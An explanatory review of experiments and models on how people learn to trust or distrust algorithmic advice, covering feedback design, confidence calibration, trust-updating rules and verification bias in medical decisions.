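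Participants had good reason to follow the AI more often than they did. Only 52 of the 609 earned more than the AI, and following it throughout would have increased profits by about 10% on average. The benefit was 3% when demand was steady and 27% when it varied widely. Participants used the AI more when demand varied widely, in 48.3% of rounds compared with 37.5% when demand was steady, but they trusted it a point less.

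Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged the AI by how closely its order matched the day's demand. When demand can be anything from 50 to 950 loaves, even the best order will usually look wrong by the end of the day. Running profits were a fairer measure, which may explain why, when demand varied widely, trust was about a point higher among people who saw them (4.48 compared with 3.49).

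Explaining how the AI calculated its orders seems to have made people use it less, although the decrease was clearly significant only when they received both explanations. The researchers concluded from participants' comments that people who understood the method thought they could do the calculation better themselves.

### When everyone knows what was right

In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 participants predicted whether real people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. After every decision, all participants learned whether they had been right. The researchers varied what participants knew about the AI before they decided. Participants practised on 10 people and then judged 40 for a bonus. The AI's predictions were correct for 80% of those 40.

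| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Participants who saw only the AI's prediction did barely better than people without an AI, and slightly worse than they would have by copying all of its answers. They had not learned to use the advice well after fifty rounds of feedback. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy made little difference. Only people who received information about the specific case did significantly better than those without an AI.

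To estimate the AI's accuracy for similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to predict where the AI would make mistakes. This model sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about others in the same group. Both this figure and the AI's confidence could mislead participants. The researchers chose the 40 cases so that the AI would be wrong about eight people, four with high figures and four with low ones. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who also saw either figure were more likely to follow wrong advice when the figure was high and less likely when it was low.

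The gains were small, about two more correct answers out of 40 than people gave without an AI. The researchers also recruited the group without an AI separately, so that comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. But the results suggest that users can make better use of feedback, or at least of the advice, when they know something about the case they are judging.

### Three models of the same task

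Users could also learn to judge cases more like the algorithm does. In *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006) examine why marketing managers often think poorly of systems that would improve their decisions. They distinguish three models of a market: the manager's mental model of which factors matter and how much, the system's statistical model, and the true model of how customers actually behave, which nobody can observe directly.

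Each pair of models may differ, and each of the three gaps has a different consequence:

- The gap between the manager's model and the system's affects whether the manager accepts the system. If the two often recommend different actions, the manager will be unsure which is right and may mark the system down for it.
- The gap between the system's model and the true one determines how good the system's advice is.
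- The gap between the manager's model and the true one determines how well the manager decides alone.

Statisticians mostly work on making the system's model more accurate. Kayande and colleagues argue that greater accuracy won't persuade managers to use the system if their own ideas remain far from its model. A manager can follow every recommendation, get better results, and still feel uneasy about advice that makes no sense to them.

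Changing a mental model takes effort and guidance on what to change. The researchers expected a different kind of feedback to help with each. Showing people how much better they could do should make them try harder, but it doesn't tell them how to improve. Corrective feedback does, for instance by pointing out that a manager gives too much weight to a customer's age. But people may adjust their answers as instructed without thinking about the reason, and go back to their old habits when the feedback stops.

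### Ten simulated fundraising campaigns

To test this, Kayande and colleagues asked 81 MBA students to act as the marketing manager of a charity with a database of 200,000 invented donors. The students had to judge which donors were worth a letter asking for money. They knew how recently and how often each donor had given, the average size of the gifts, and the donor's age.

The researchers had decided how these factors would affect donations. They rescaled each factor to run from 0 to 1 and gave every donor a score from 0 to 100:

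score = 20 − 20*r* + 40*f* + 10*m* + 30*a*

Here *r* is the time since the last gift, *f* is the number of gifts in the past five years, *m* is their average size and *a* is the donor's age. A donor who receives a letter then gives with probability:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(5 − score/20))

The chance of giving was 0.67% for a donor with a score of 0 and 50% for a donor with a score of 100. A letter cost $2 and a donation was always $20, so a letter was worth sending if the donor had more than a 10% chance of giving, which required a score above about 56. The students knew from the start that recent, frequent, generous and older donors were more likely to give, but they had to work out how much each factor mattered.

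They did this by rating 20 donors from 0 to 100. The researchers inferred each person's weights for the factors from these ratings instead of asking for them, because people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. Suppose Maria rates two donors who differ only in how often they have given. She gives 75 to the one who gives most often and 45 to the one who gives least often, so her weight for frequency is 30 instead of the correct 40. Real donors differ in several ways at once, but a linear regression can find the four weights that come closest to reproducing all 20 ratings. To help separate the weights, the researchers made sure the factors were almost unrelated among the 20 donors.

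The system then used the student's weights to score all 200,000 donors, picked the ones who seemed worth a letter, and predicted the financial result. Each student rated the same 20 donors in ten simulated campaigns and received one of four kinds of feedback after each:

- the predicted revenue from their ratings, such as $76,654
- the predicted revenue and the best attainable revenue, such as $99,934
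- the predicted revenue and corrective feedback, such as a message that they were greatly overestimating the importance of frequency
- all three

Students who saw only the predicted revenue were in effect doing what-if analysis without guidance. A patient student could have changed one weight at a time, but a student who gave more weight to frequency and less to age at once might see the revenue stay the same, because one change was right and the other was wrong.

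### Lasting and temporary learning

After the ten simulations, the students rated the same 20 donors again, this time for a campaign that affected their pay. They then rated 20 new donors from the same database without help from the system. Rating the new donors was the real test of learning, because students who had only adjusted individual ratings until the revenue rose would have learned nothing they could apply to other donors.

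The researchers measured how far each student's weights were from the true ones:

distance = √(Σ *w*(*b* − *t*)²)

For each factor, *b* is the student's weight, *t* is the true weight and *w* is the factor's importance, so a mistake about frequency counts for more than the same mistake about the size of past gifts. Lasting learning is the starting distance minus the distance on the new donors. Temporary learning is the improvement that disappears when the student moves from the familiar donors to the new ones. For example, a student who starts at a distance of 40, gets down to 25 on the familiar donors and goes back up to 32 on the new ones has 8 points of lasting learning and 7 of temporary learning. (Kayande and colleagues call lasting learning "deep learning", but it has nothing to do with neural networks.)

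The table shows the averages for 72 students. It excludes nine others whose first ratings were too inconsistent to suggest any clear mental model.

| Feedback | Lasting learning | Temporary learning | Financial result, familiar donors | Financial result, new donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted revenue only | 0.25 | 4.52 | $76,328 | $61,583 |
| With best attainable revenue | 5.34 | 4.97 | $77,860 | $62,301 |
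| With corrective feedback | 5.40 | 6.33 | $84,226 | $62,778 |
| With both | 12.45 | 2.41 | $85,118 | $76,402 |

Students who saw only the predicted revenue improved a little on the familiar donors, but about 95% of that improvement disappeared with the new donors. Students who received both kinds of extra feedback kept about 84% of their improvement.

Testing a system only while corrective feedback is available may overstate how much users have learned. On the familiar donors, students given only corrective feedback did almost as well as students given both kinds of feedback. On the new donors, they did barely better than students who saw only the predicted revenue. Students also reported slightly less effort when they received corrective feedback, and slightly more when they saw the best attainable revenue. This is consistent with the idea that people who are given corrections may rely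 on them instead of thinking for themselves.

The experiment had only 16 to 20 students in each group. Kayande and colleagues used one-sided tests for learning, which count only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, the advantage of both kinds of feedback over either one alone would just miss significance. The students' pay is stronger evidence, because those who received both kinds earned significantly more than every other group on a two-sided test. The published 2009 article, *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, also concludes that the two kinds of feedback work together and that either one has little effect alone.

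### Did learning improve opinions of the system?

After learning their financial results, students rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they would definitely recommend such a system to direct marketers. Each point of lasting learning went with a rating 0.045 points higher. Multiplying this by the average learning in each group gives a rough idea of what the feedback was worth:

| Feedback | Lasting learning | Expected increase in rating |
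|---|---|---|
| Predicted revenue only | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| With best attainable revenue | 5.34 | 0.24 |
| With corrective feedback | 5.40 | 0.24 |
| With both | 12.45 | 0.56 |

An increase of about half a point on a five-point scale is large enough to matter, but it is an estimate from the regression, not a difference between the groups' actual ratings. The researchers also didn't assign people to learn more or less, so students who enjoyed the task may have both learned more and liked the system better.

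Temporary learning had no significant relationship with the ratings, and neither did the amount students earned. The earnings result is surprising, because gig workers in Chen and colleagues' study trusted their tool more on days when they earned at least as much as it had estimated. The result suggests that people may value a system for helping them understand a task, and not only for the money it makes them. But students who learned more also tended to earn more, so an analysis of 72 people can't separate learning from earnings very well.

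The rating measured approval, which may not lead to use. Kayande and colleagues didn't give students a choice between the system's recommendations and their own, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure adoption directly. They also expect experienced managers to have stronger beliefs than MBA students, which could make the managers' beliefs harder to change.

### The same feedback could teach a bad model

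Another important limitation of the experiment is that the system used exactly the same weights as the true model, so any student who moved closer to the system also moved closer to the truth. Real systems are never that accurate, and some are much worse.

Suppose the charity's system was built on faulty data and gave age no weight, when the true weight is 30. Maria starts by giving age a weight of 25, which is nearly right. She would get corrective feedback that she was overestimating the importance of age, and after a few rounds she might lower the weight to 5.

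| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's weight for age | 25 | 5 |
| Difference from the system's weight (0) | 25 | 5 |
| Difference from the true weight (30) | 5 | 25 |

Maria and the system would now agree, and she might well rate it more highly, although her own judgment had become much worse. The figure for the best attainable revenue wouldn't help her notice, because it would come from the same faulty model. Kayande and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people's opinions would improve in this situation, because its participants were right whenever they agreed with the system. But their explanation, that people are more comfortable with advice that matches their own thinking, gives no reason to expect users to notice that the system they agreed with was wrong.

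Outcome feedback would offer some protection. If Maria sent real letters, she could compare the donations with the system's prediction, and a large shortfall would suggest something was wrong. Users have trouble learning from results which weights to use, but results are the only independent evidence of whether the system's weights are any good. A designer who adds corrective feedback therefore has more reason to show users the system's record on real cases, including cases not used to build it.

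### Foremen cutting timber

Kayande and colleagues cite a simulator at the timber company Weyerhaeuser, described by Lembersky and Chi (1986), as a practical example of their approach. Foremen there had to decide how to cut tree stems into logs. This is difficult because the most valuable first cut may leave a remainder worth little. Suppose a 10-metre stem could yield either a 7-metre log worth $50 and a 3-metre log worth $5, or two 5-metre logs worth $30 each. Taking the most valuable log first would yield $55 instead of $60.

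The company had a program that calculated the most profitable cuts using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by first solving smaller ones, such as the best way to cut each shorter length. The company needed the foremen to accept new cutting instructions based on this program. The foremen first used the simulator to cut a sample of stems from their region according to their old instructions and saw the results, then cut the same stems according to the new ones. The company also encouraged them to try any other cutting patterns they liked. Lembersky and Chi report that the foremen "readily embraced the new instructions".

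This resembles the combination that worked best for the students. The foremen could see how much more a stem could be worth, and the new instructions showed them how to get that extra value. They also had two advantages over most users of outcome feedback. They cut the same stems both ways, so they couldn't attribute a better result to better trees. They could also try their own ideas to check whether the program had missed something they knew about.

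Unlike planners who use a what-if tool with no benchmark, the foremen could also compare their own solutions with a strong one. A foreman whose favourite pattern did worse than the program's would have seen this immediately.

Still, this success was reported by people who worked on the project, and there was no comparison group. The foremen may have been influenced by the experienced field expert who sponsored and took part in the sessions, or by knowing that their employer wanted the new instructions. The simulator's predictions also had to be accurate for the exercise to teach the right lesson, and accuracy is probably easier to achieve for the dimensions and prices of logs than for the behaviour of donors.

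### Learning when to ask for help

Sometimes users only need to learn when an algorithm is better than they are, not how it weighs the evidence. Experiments published in 2022 tested this with an aid that was right 70% of the time. In most of them, students watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. Without help, they were right about 95% of the time on easy displays but did little better than guessing on hard ones. The aid was equally accurate on both, and the researchers told the students so.

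The best strategy was to ignore the aid on easy displays and follow it on hard ones. If half the displays are hard and a student gets 53% of those right alone, the possible strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Easy displays | Hard displays | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the aid | 95% | 53% | 74% |
| Always follow the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow it only on hard displays | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

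In one experiment, 162 students could request the aid's advice, which took a second to appear. They requested it on about 35% of hard displays and only 8% of easy ones. Their overall accuracy was about 78%, so they gained roughly half of what the best strategy would have given them. Similarly, people in the 40-round forecasting experiment delegated only about half their forecasts by the end.

Half the students had practised on hard displays as well as easy ones, with feedback after every answer. They later requested advice on 40% of hard displays, compared with 30% for students who had practised only on easy ones. The extra practice didn't make them noticeably better at judging the dots. It probably helped by showing them how bad they were at it, which they could not have learned from the aid's accuracy alone.

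Some students also saw a summary of their scores after each block of 80 displays, but the summaries had no consistent effect. Among students who had practised only on easy displays, those who saw the summaries asked for advice less often. They may have used the scores to track their progress and kept trying to improve at a task that almost nobody could master.

In a further experiment with 65 students, the summaries showed the aid's scores alongside the student's own. The researchers also told about half the students that using the aid for hard displays would get 70% of them right, and that nobody in the previous experiment had managed more than 65%. These students asked for advice on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Several participants said they wanted to compete with the algorithm and saw its advice as a crutch.

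## How does trust change from one trial to the next?

Most of these experiments compared people's trust or reliance at two or three points in time, so they don't show how it changed in between. Some users come to trust an algorithm gradually, while others stay wary long after it has stopped making mistakes. To explain this difference, researchers need a rule for how each result changes what a user expects. Most proposed rules start from prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the user expected.

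Suppose Nadia thinks that a forecasting program has a 70% chance of being right. If a right forecast counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the prediction error is 0.3 when the program is right and −0.7 when it is wrong. Nadia then moves her expectation by a fixed share of the error. Psychologists call this share the learning rate, *α*:

new expectation = old expectation + *α*(result − old expectation)

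With *α* at 0.1, a right forecast raises her expectation to 73% and a wrong one lowers it to 63%. She applies the same rule to both, but the mistake changes her expectation more than twice as much because she was expecting a success. This may partly explain why people react more harshly to algorithms' mistakes than to other people's, if they expected more of the algorithm to begin with. If the program is right 70% of the time, the frequent small rises and occasional large falls cancel out on average, and her expectation stays around 70%.

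This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning. It gives Nadia a single expectation for every forecast, but many AI systems also show a confidence figure with each answer, and users have to learn how reliable that figure is.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, extended the rule to cover stated confidence. In their model, a user turns the AI's confidence, *c*, into a perceived accuracy, *v*, which is the chance the user gives the answer of being right:

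ln(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

The expressions on each side are log-odds, which are 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. They have no upper or lower limit, so the user can keep adding to them without the probability exceeding 100%.

*b* is the user's baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence. *w* is the user's sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with *b* at 0 and *w* at 1 believes the AI is as accurate as its stated confidence. Someone with *w* at 0 ignores its confidence, and someone with a negative *w* thinks the AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is high.

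After each answer, the user learns whether the AI was right (*g* = 1) or wrong (*g* = 0) and adjusts both numbers:

new *b* = *b* + *α*(*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α*(*g* − *v*) × ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Li and Steyvers estimated that people start with baseline trust (*b*) at about 0.60 and sensitivity (*w*) at about 0.69. Suppose such a person has a learning rate of 0.18 for both numbers, and the AI gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the person's log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or 2.12, which is a perceived accuracy of 89%. The prediction error is −0.89. Baseline trust falls by 0.18 × 0.89 to 0.44, and sensitivity falls by 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 to 0.34. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the person will give it a 76% chance of being right.

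The table shows how this one answer changes perceived accuracy at other levels of confidence, and how a right answer would have changed it.

| AI's stated confidence | Perceived accuracy before | After a wrong answer at 90% confidence | After a right answer at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| 90% | 89% | 76% | 90% |

The mistake lowers perceived accuracy at 90% confidence by 13 points, while a correct answer would have raised it by only 1. It would take about five correct answers at the same confidence to bring it back to 89%. The mistake also makes the AI's least confident answers look more accurate, because the person sees less difference between high and low confidence. That adjustment is sensible if the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. But a well-calibrated AI will still be wrong one time in ten when it states 90% confidence,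 and a user who learns this fast will overreact to each of those mistakes.

### Fifty trials with a misleading signal

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each to test whether people could learn to correct for a misleading signal. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer for which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence level. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent if they had judged correctly.

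The display always had equal numbers of each colour, so participants could learn nothing from the dots. The AI was "right" half the time, so always accepting or always rejecting its answers wouldn't work well either. They had to learn what its confidence meant. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of signal.

| Confidence signal | Best rule | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
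|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI about as well as they learned the standard signal. In the fitted model, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose from around 0.6 to between 2.7 and 2.9 with all three signals. Participants still fell short of the 97% that an ideal judge could have reached. With the overconfident AI, the final averages imply that people accepted answers above about 66% confidence, when they should have accepted only those above 75%.

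The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed people as learners if they judged more than 60% of trials 31 to 50 correctly. By this standard, 44% of people with the reversed signal did not learn, compared with under 15% for each of the other signals. This cutoff is imprecise, because about 13% of people who guessed would pass and about 23% of people with a true accuracy of 70% would fail.

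The people who failed came to treat the AI's confidence as meaningless, and their average sensitivity to it ended at 0.01. The learners' average sensitivity fell to −2.15, which means they took high confidence as a sign that the AI was wrong. The learners also adjusted their sensitivity much faster after the AI's mistakes, with a learning rate of 0.50 compared with 0.015. People seem to find it easier to stop trusting a signal than to start reading it in reverse.

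Li and Steyvers also found that people learned at different rates from right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after mistakes (a learning rate of 0.46, compared with 0.29 after right answers), but sensitivity changed faster after right answers (0.55, compared with 0.05 after mistakes). Both patterns reversed with the underconfident AI. The researchers conclude that people learn most from the results that reveal most about the AI.

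Another possible explanation is that the estimated rates partly reflect the form of the equations. A person facing an overconfident AI needs to lower *b* and raise *w*, but the equations lower both after a confident mistake. The model can therefore reach the right combination only if mistakes mainly change *b* and successes mainly change *w*. The model predicted 75% of people's individual judgments, compared with 50% for guessing, so other accounts of how they learned remain possible.

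In some ways, the task also made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers far better than most real systems' confidence does, and participants got feedback every time. (In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people came to rely more on helpful chatbots than on unhelpful ones only when they got feedback.) But participants had no knowledge of their own to check the AI against. A doctor who can see that a confident diagnosis makes no sense might notice sooner that the confidence signal is reversed.

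### Do early results count for more?

If users learn at a constant rate, their first impressions should fade. With a learning rate (*α*) of 0.1, each new result reduces the influence of all earlier results by a tenth, so the first result loses about 90% of its influence after 22 more. If a bad start does lasting damage to trust, users must be learning in some other way.

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) tested this with 201 people in three sessions over a week. In each session, participants did two searches, each for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent. They could look through the houses themselves or ask a recommendation system. Within a session, the system was either always right or always wrong, which gave eight orders over the three sessions, with 24 to 26 people in each. Participants rated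 their trust in the system after every session.

People whose only good session came first reported more trust on average across the three sessions than people whose only good session came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter. But among people who had two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. Trust also recovered when a bad session was followed by two good ones, rising after each good session.

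Averaging trust ratings over the three sessions favours an early success even if first impressions have no special effect, because a good first session can raise all three ratings while a good last session can raise only one. The table shows how trust would change for someone who starts at 50% and updates it after each session with a constant learning rate of 0.5.

| Order of sessions | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
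|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 75% | 38% | 19% | 44% |
| Bad, bad, good | 25% | 13% | 56% | 31% |

This person gives the most recent session the most weight and ends up trusting the system more if the good session comes last, but the average makes the first session seem to matter most.

Participants' behaviour at the start of the third session is a fairer test of whether first impressions last. By then, four of the groups had had one good session and one bad one. In the next search, 58% of those who had the good session first asked the system for help, compared with 65% of those who had it second. The difference is small and the opposite of what a first-impression effect would produce, but the groups are too small to rule one out. Two other groups had each had two bad sessions, yet 33% of one asked for help compared with 63% of the other, a difference that can only be chance.

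In two studies reported in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), a total of 401 participants made financial predictions for 18 days with advice from a human or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, they used the algorithm's advice less than the human's. This penalty followed a logarithmic curve, strong at first and then levelling off. On such a curve, about half of the total change over 18 days comes in the first four.

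Chacon and colleagues conclude that first impressions are crucial. Their results suggest that people make up their minds early, but a steady learning rate would produce a similar curve. Suppose Nadia uses a program once a day and expects it to be right 70% of the time, but it is right only 30% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, she will lose an average of 4 points of trust on the first day and less than 1 point on the eighteenth, because by then her expectation is much closer to 30%. To show that early results have a lasting influence, an experiment would have to improve the algorithm partway through and see whether people who had a bad start ever caught up.

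Use levels off differently for different people. *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* reports two studies in which 427 people predicted exchange rates or temperatures over nine days. Engineers used inaccurate algorithms significantly less over time, and this trend differed from the other participants'.

### Slow learning or no learning?

Researchers can follow learning more closely by asking people after every result what they expect next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) did this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* with 240 people who used a simulated AI for three tasks. The AI was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the right answer,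 and then rated the AI's chance of being right on the next trial.

The researchers compared these ratings with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For an AI whose accuracy stays the same, the change after result number *t* should be:

(result − expectation) ÷ (*n*₀ + *t*)

Here *n*₀ is the number of past results that the user's starting belief counts for. The learning rate is 1 ÷ (*n*₀ + *t*), so it shrinks as evidence builds up. To estimate *n*₀, the researchers asked people at the start of each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. For example, someone who starts at 60% and would move to 64% after a right answer or 54% after a wrong one has an *n*₀ of 9. A wrong answer should then lower that person's expectation by 6 points on the first trial, but by only about 3 points on the tenth if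 they are still at 60%.

On average, people changed their ratings of the AI in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. They also carried expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because the AI's accuracy at one task was unrelated to its accuracy at another. But participants couldn't have known that in advance, and it isn't foolish to expect a system that is good at one thing to be fairly good at others.

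If people's ratings change on average by half as much as Bayes' rule requires, they could be making half the required change every time, or the full change about half the time and none otherwise. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data to find out which, in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). They found that 67.3% of ratings did not change after feedback. Among those that did, the average change was 95% of what Bayes' rule required. Much of the shortfall in the overall average therefore came from ratings that did not change.

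Selecting only the ratings that changed leaves out the smallest steps and makes the typical step look larger, so this doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they start learning. An unchanged rating also doesn't prove that the person learned nothing. Someone who answers in multiples of ten may feel slightly less sure of the AI after a mistake and still enter 60. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a belief stayed fixed or changed too little for the person to report.

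Some people seemed to miss something they could have learned. Participants who never changed a rating in all 30 trials started about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average, and they were just as far off at the end of each task. The others started equally far away but ended up about 21 points off. People were more likely to change a rating when the feedback was further from what they expected. They also changed their ratings slightly more often early in a task, in 36–37% of cases over the first three trials and about 29–33% after that.

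The researchers also fitted 18 rules to each person's ratings for each task. A rule with no change fitted best in 35.5% of the cases they could classify, and one with different learning rates for good and bad news fitted best in 26.1%. But ten ratings are too few to identify an individual's rule with confidence. When the researchers simulated people whose ratings varied only at random, their method classified them correctly only 60% of the time.

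### Recovering from a run of mistakes

The difference between these ways of learning matters most after an algorithm has performed badly. Suppose a user correctly expects an algorithm to be right 80% of the time, but its first five answers are all wrong by chance. After that, it is right 80% of the time. The table shows the user's expectation under three rules, ignoring further chance variation.

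| How the user learns | After the five mistakes | 20 answers later | 45 answers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady learning rate of 0.1 | 47% | 76% | 80% |
| Shrinking learning rate (Bayes' rule with *n*₀ = 9) | 51% | 68% | 73% |
| Threshold (Bayes' rule, but ignoring any change under 10 points) | 55% | 66% | 66% |

The user with the steady rate loses the most trust but recovers completely, because the old mistakes lose their influence. The user who follows Bayes' rule always gives the five mistakes as much weight as any other five results, so recovery slows as the record grows. The user with a threshold loses the least trust at first, but then their trust stays the same for a long time because each new success adds too little to be worth a change of mind. If the program is right 80% of the time, this user's trust would next change about 80 answers after the mistakes.

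In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with the AI's confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the AI had been right. For some participants, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy throughout. Others saw ten answers like that, then five that were confidently wrong, then 45 more where confidence was a good guide again.

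People who saw the five confident mistakes bet less afterwards, and their bets hardly recovered. They bet 5.4 cents on average up to the fortieth question and 5.3 cents after it, while people who saw no such mistakes bet 6.6 and then 6.8 cents. A steady learning rate of 0.1 would have removed nearly all of the difference by then, so a shrinking learning rate or a threshold fits the result better.

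However, the bets measured people's confidence in their own judgment of the AI, because they could also win by betting that it was wrong. The accuracy of that judgment recovered. After the fortieth question, people who had seen five confident mistakes judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for those who had seen none. But they were still less willing to bet money on their judgments, an effect that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

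*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) also supports a shrinking rate. It uses data from 39 people who rated their trust in four simulated drones after each of 100 attempts to detect threats. In its model, users keep running totals of good and bad experiences, and trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. A mistake changes trust a lot when the totals are small and very little once they are large. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for adapted versions of two older models without this kind of shrinking rate.

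For most participants, a failure added more to the bad total than a success added to the good one. If failures count double and the drones are right 80% of the time, trust will eventually settle at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or 0.67, and more experience won't raise it to 0.8. The model did not fit everybody. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four people reported almost no trust from beginning to end.

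A shrinking learning rate is best when the algorithm never changes, but companies update their software. Suppose someone with an *n*₀ of 9 has seen 200 answers from a program that was right 80% of the time, and a faulty update reduces this to 50%. After 50 more answers, this user would still estimate the program's accuracy at 74% if they applied Bayes' rule as though it had never changed, while a user with a steady learning rate of 0.1 would have reached 50%. A shrinking rate keeps experienced users from overreacting to bad luck, but it also makes them slow to notice that a program has got worse.

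If a user's learning rate rises after large surprises, their trust could stay steady while results are roughly as expected and change faster after a run of unexpected mistakes. It would also recover faster if the mistakes turned out to be bad luck, because the successes that followed would be surprising too. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) uses this kind of learning rule to describe how listeners learned what to expect from music that followed a "like" or "dislike" cue.

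## What happens when users never learn whether the advice was right?

Every rule for updating trust starts from a result, but outside the laboratory users often don't have one. Jones and colleagues point out that many personal, historical and political questions are never decisively resolved. In other cases the result is late or hard to interpret. Advice about diet or careers can take years to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. Users may also see results for only some of their decisions. A lender finds out whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans, but not whether those it rejects would have.

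Partial results may be the most treacherous, because users do get accurate feedback and may not notice that the rest is missing.

### A doctor who sees only the biopsies

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of this problem. A doctor sees one patient after another and decides whether to do a biopsy. She forms her own opinion, sees a machine's recommendation, and does the biopsy if the chance of disease seems high enough. The model makes four main assumptions:

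- The machine is either better or worse than the doctor. She knows how accurate each kind would be, but not which kind she has.
- The machine's accuracy never changes, and its errors are unrelated to hers.
- The stakes are high, so she makes the best decision she can for each patient and never does a biopsy just to test the machine.
- She finds out whether the machine was right only if she does the biopsy, and she changes her opinion of it only then. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this "verification bias".

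Suppose the doctor is right about 80% of patients who have cancer and 80% of those who don't. The better kind of machine is right about 90% of each group, and the worse kind about 70%. One patient in ten has cancer, and a biopsy is worth doing if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. With these numbers, the doctor does best to follow the machine whenever she thinks it is probably the better kind, and her own judgment otherwise.

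After each biopsy, she uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that she has the better machine. A right recommendation multiplies the odds by 90/70, or about 1.29. A wrong one multiplies them by 10/30, so it takes more than four right recommendations to make up for one mistake. In the long run, her trust will rise only if more than about 81% of the recommendations she can check are right.

Now suppose she does have the better machine and follows it for 1,000 patients. It recommends biopsies for 90 of the 100 who have cancer and for 90 of the 900 who don't. The biopsies show her that half of these recommendations were wrong. The machine also correctly advises against a biopsy for 810 healthy patients, but she never verifies those cases and doesn't count them. Her trust falls until she goes back to her own judgment.

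The doctor then does biopsies on 80 patients with cancer and 180 without, and compares the results with the machine's recommendations. The machine was right for 90% of them, so her trust recovers and she starts following it again. This cycle never ends, so she keeps overruling a machine that is better than she is but never rejects it for good.

People can make a different mistake when most cases call for action. Suppose a surgeon has the worse machine, with the same accuracies as before, but 80% of his patients need an operation, and he operates only when a patient has at least an 80% chance of needing it. If he follows the machine for 1,000 patients, he will operate on 560 who need it and 60 who don't, so about 90% of the recommendations he can check will be right. He never learns that another 240 patients needed an operation and didn't get one.

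| True type of machine | Share of patients who need action | Whose judgment the user follows | Cases the user can check, per 1,000 | Machine right in those cases | Trust in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better (90% accurate) | 10% | The machine's | 180 | 50% | Falls |
| Better (90% accurate) | 10% | Their own | 260 | 90% | Rises |
| Worse (70% accurate) | 80% | The machine's | 620 | 90% | Rises |
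| Worse (70% accurate) | 80% | Their own | 680 | 70% | Falls |

Whether the surgeon trusts or distrusts the machine, the results he sees justify his opinion and reinforce it. His starting opinion and some early luck determine which view he eventually settles on.

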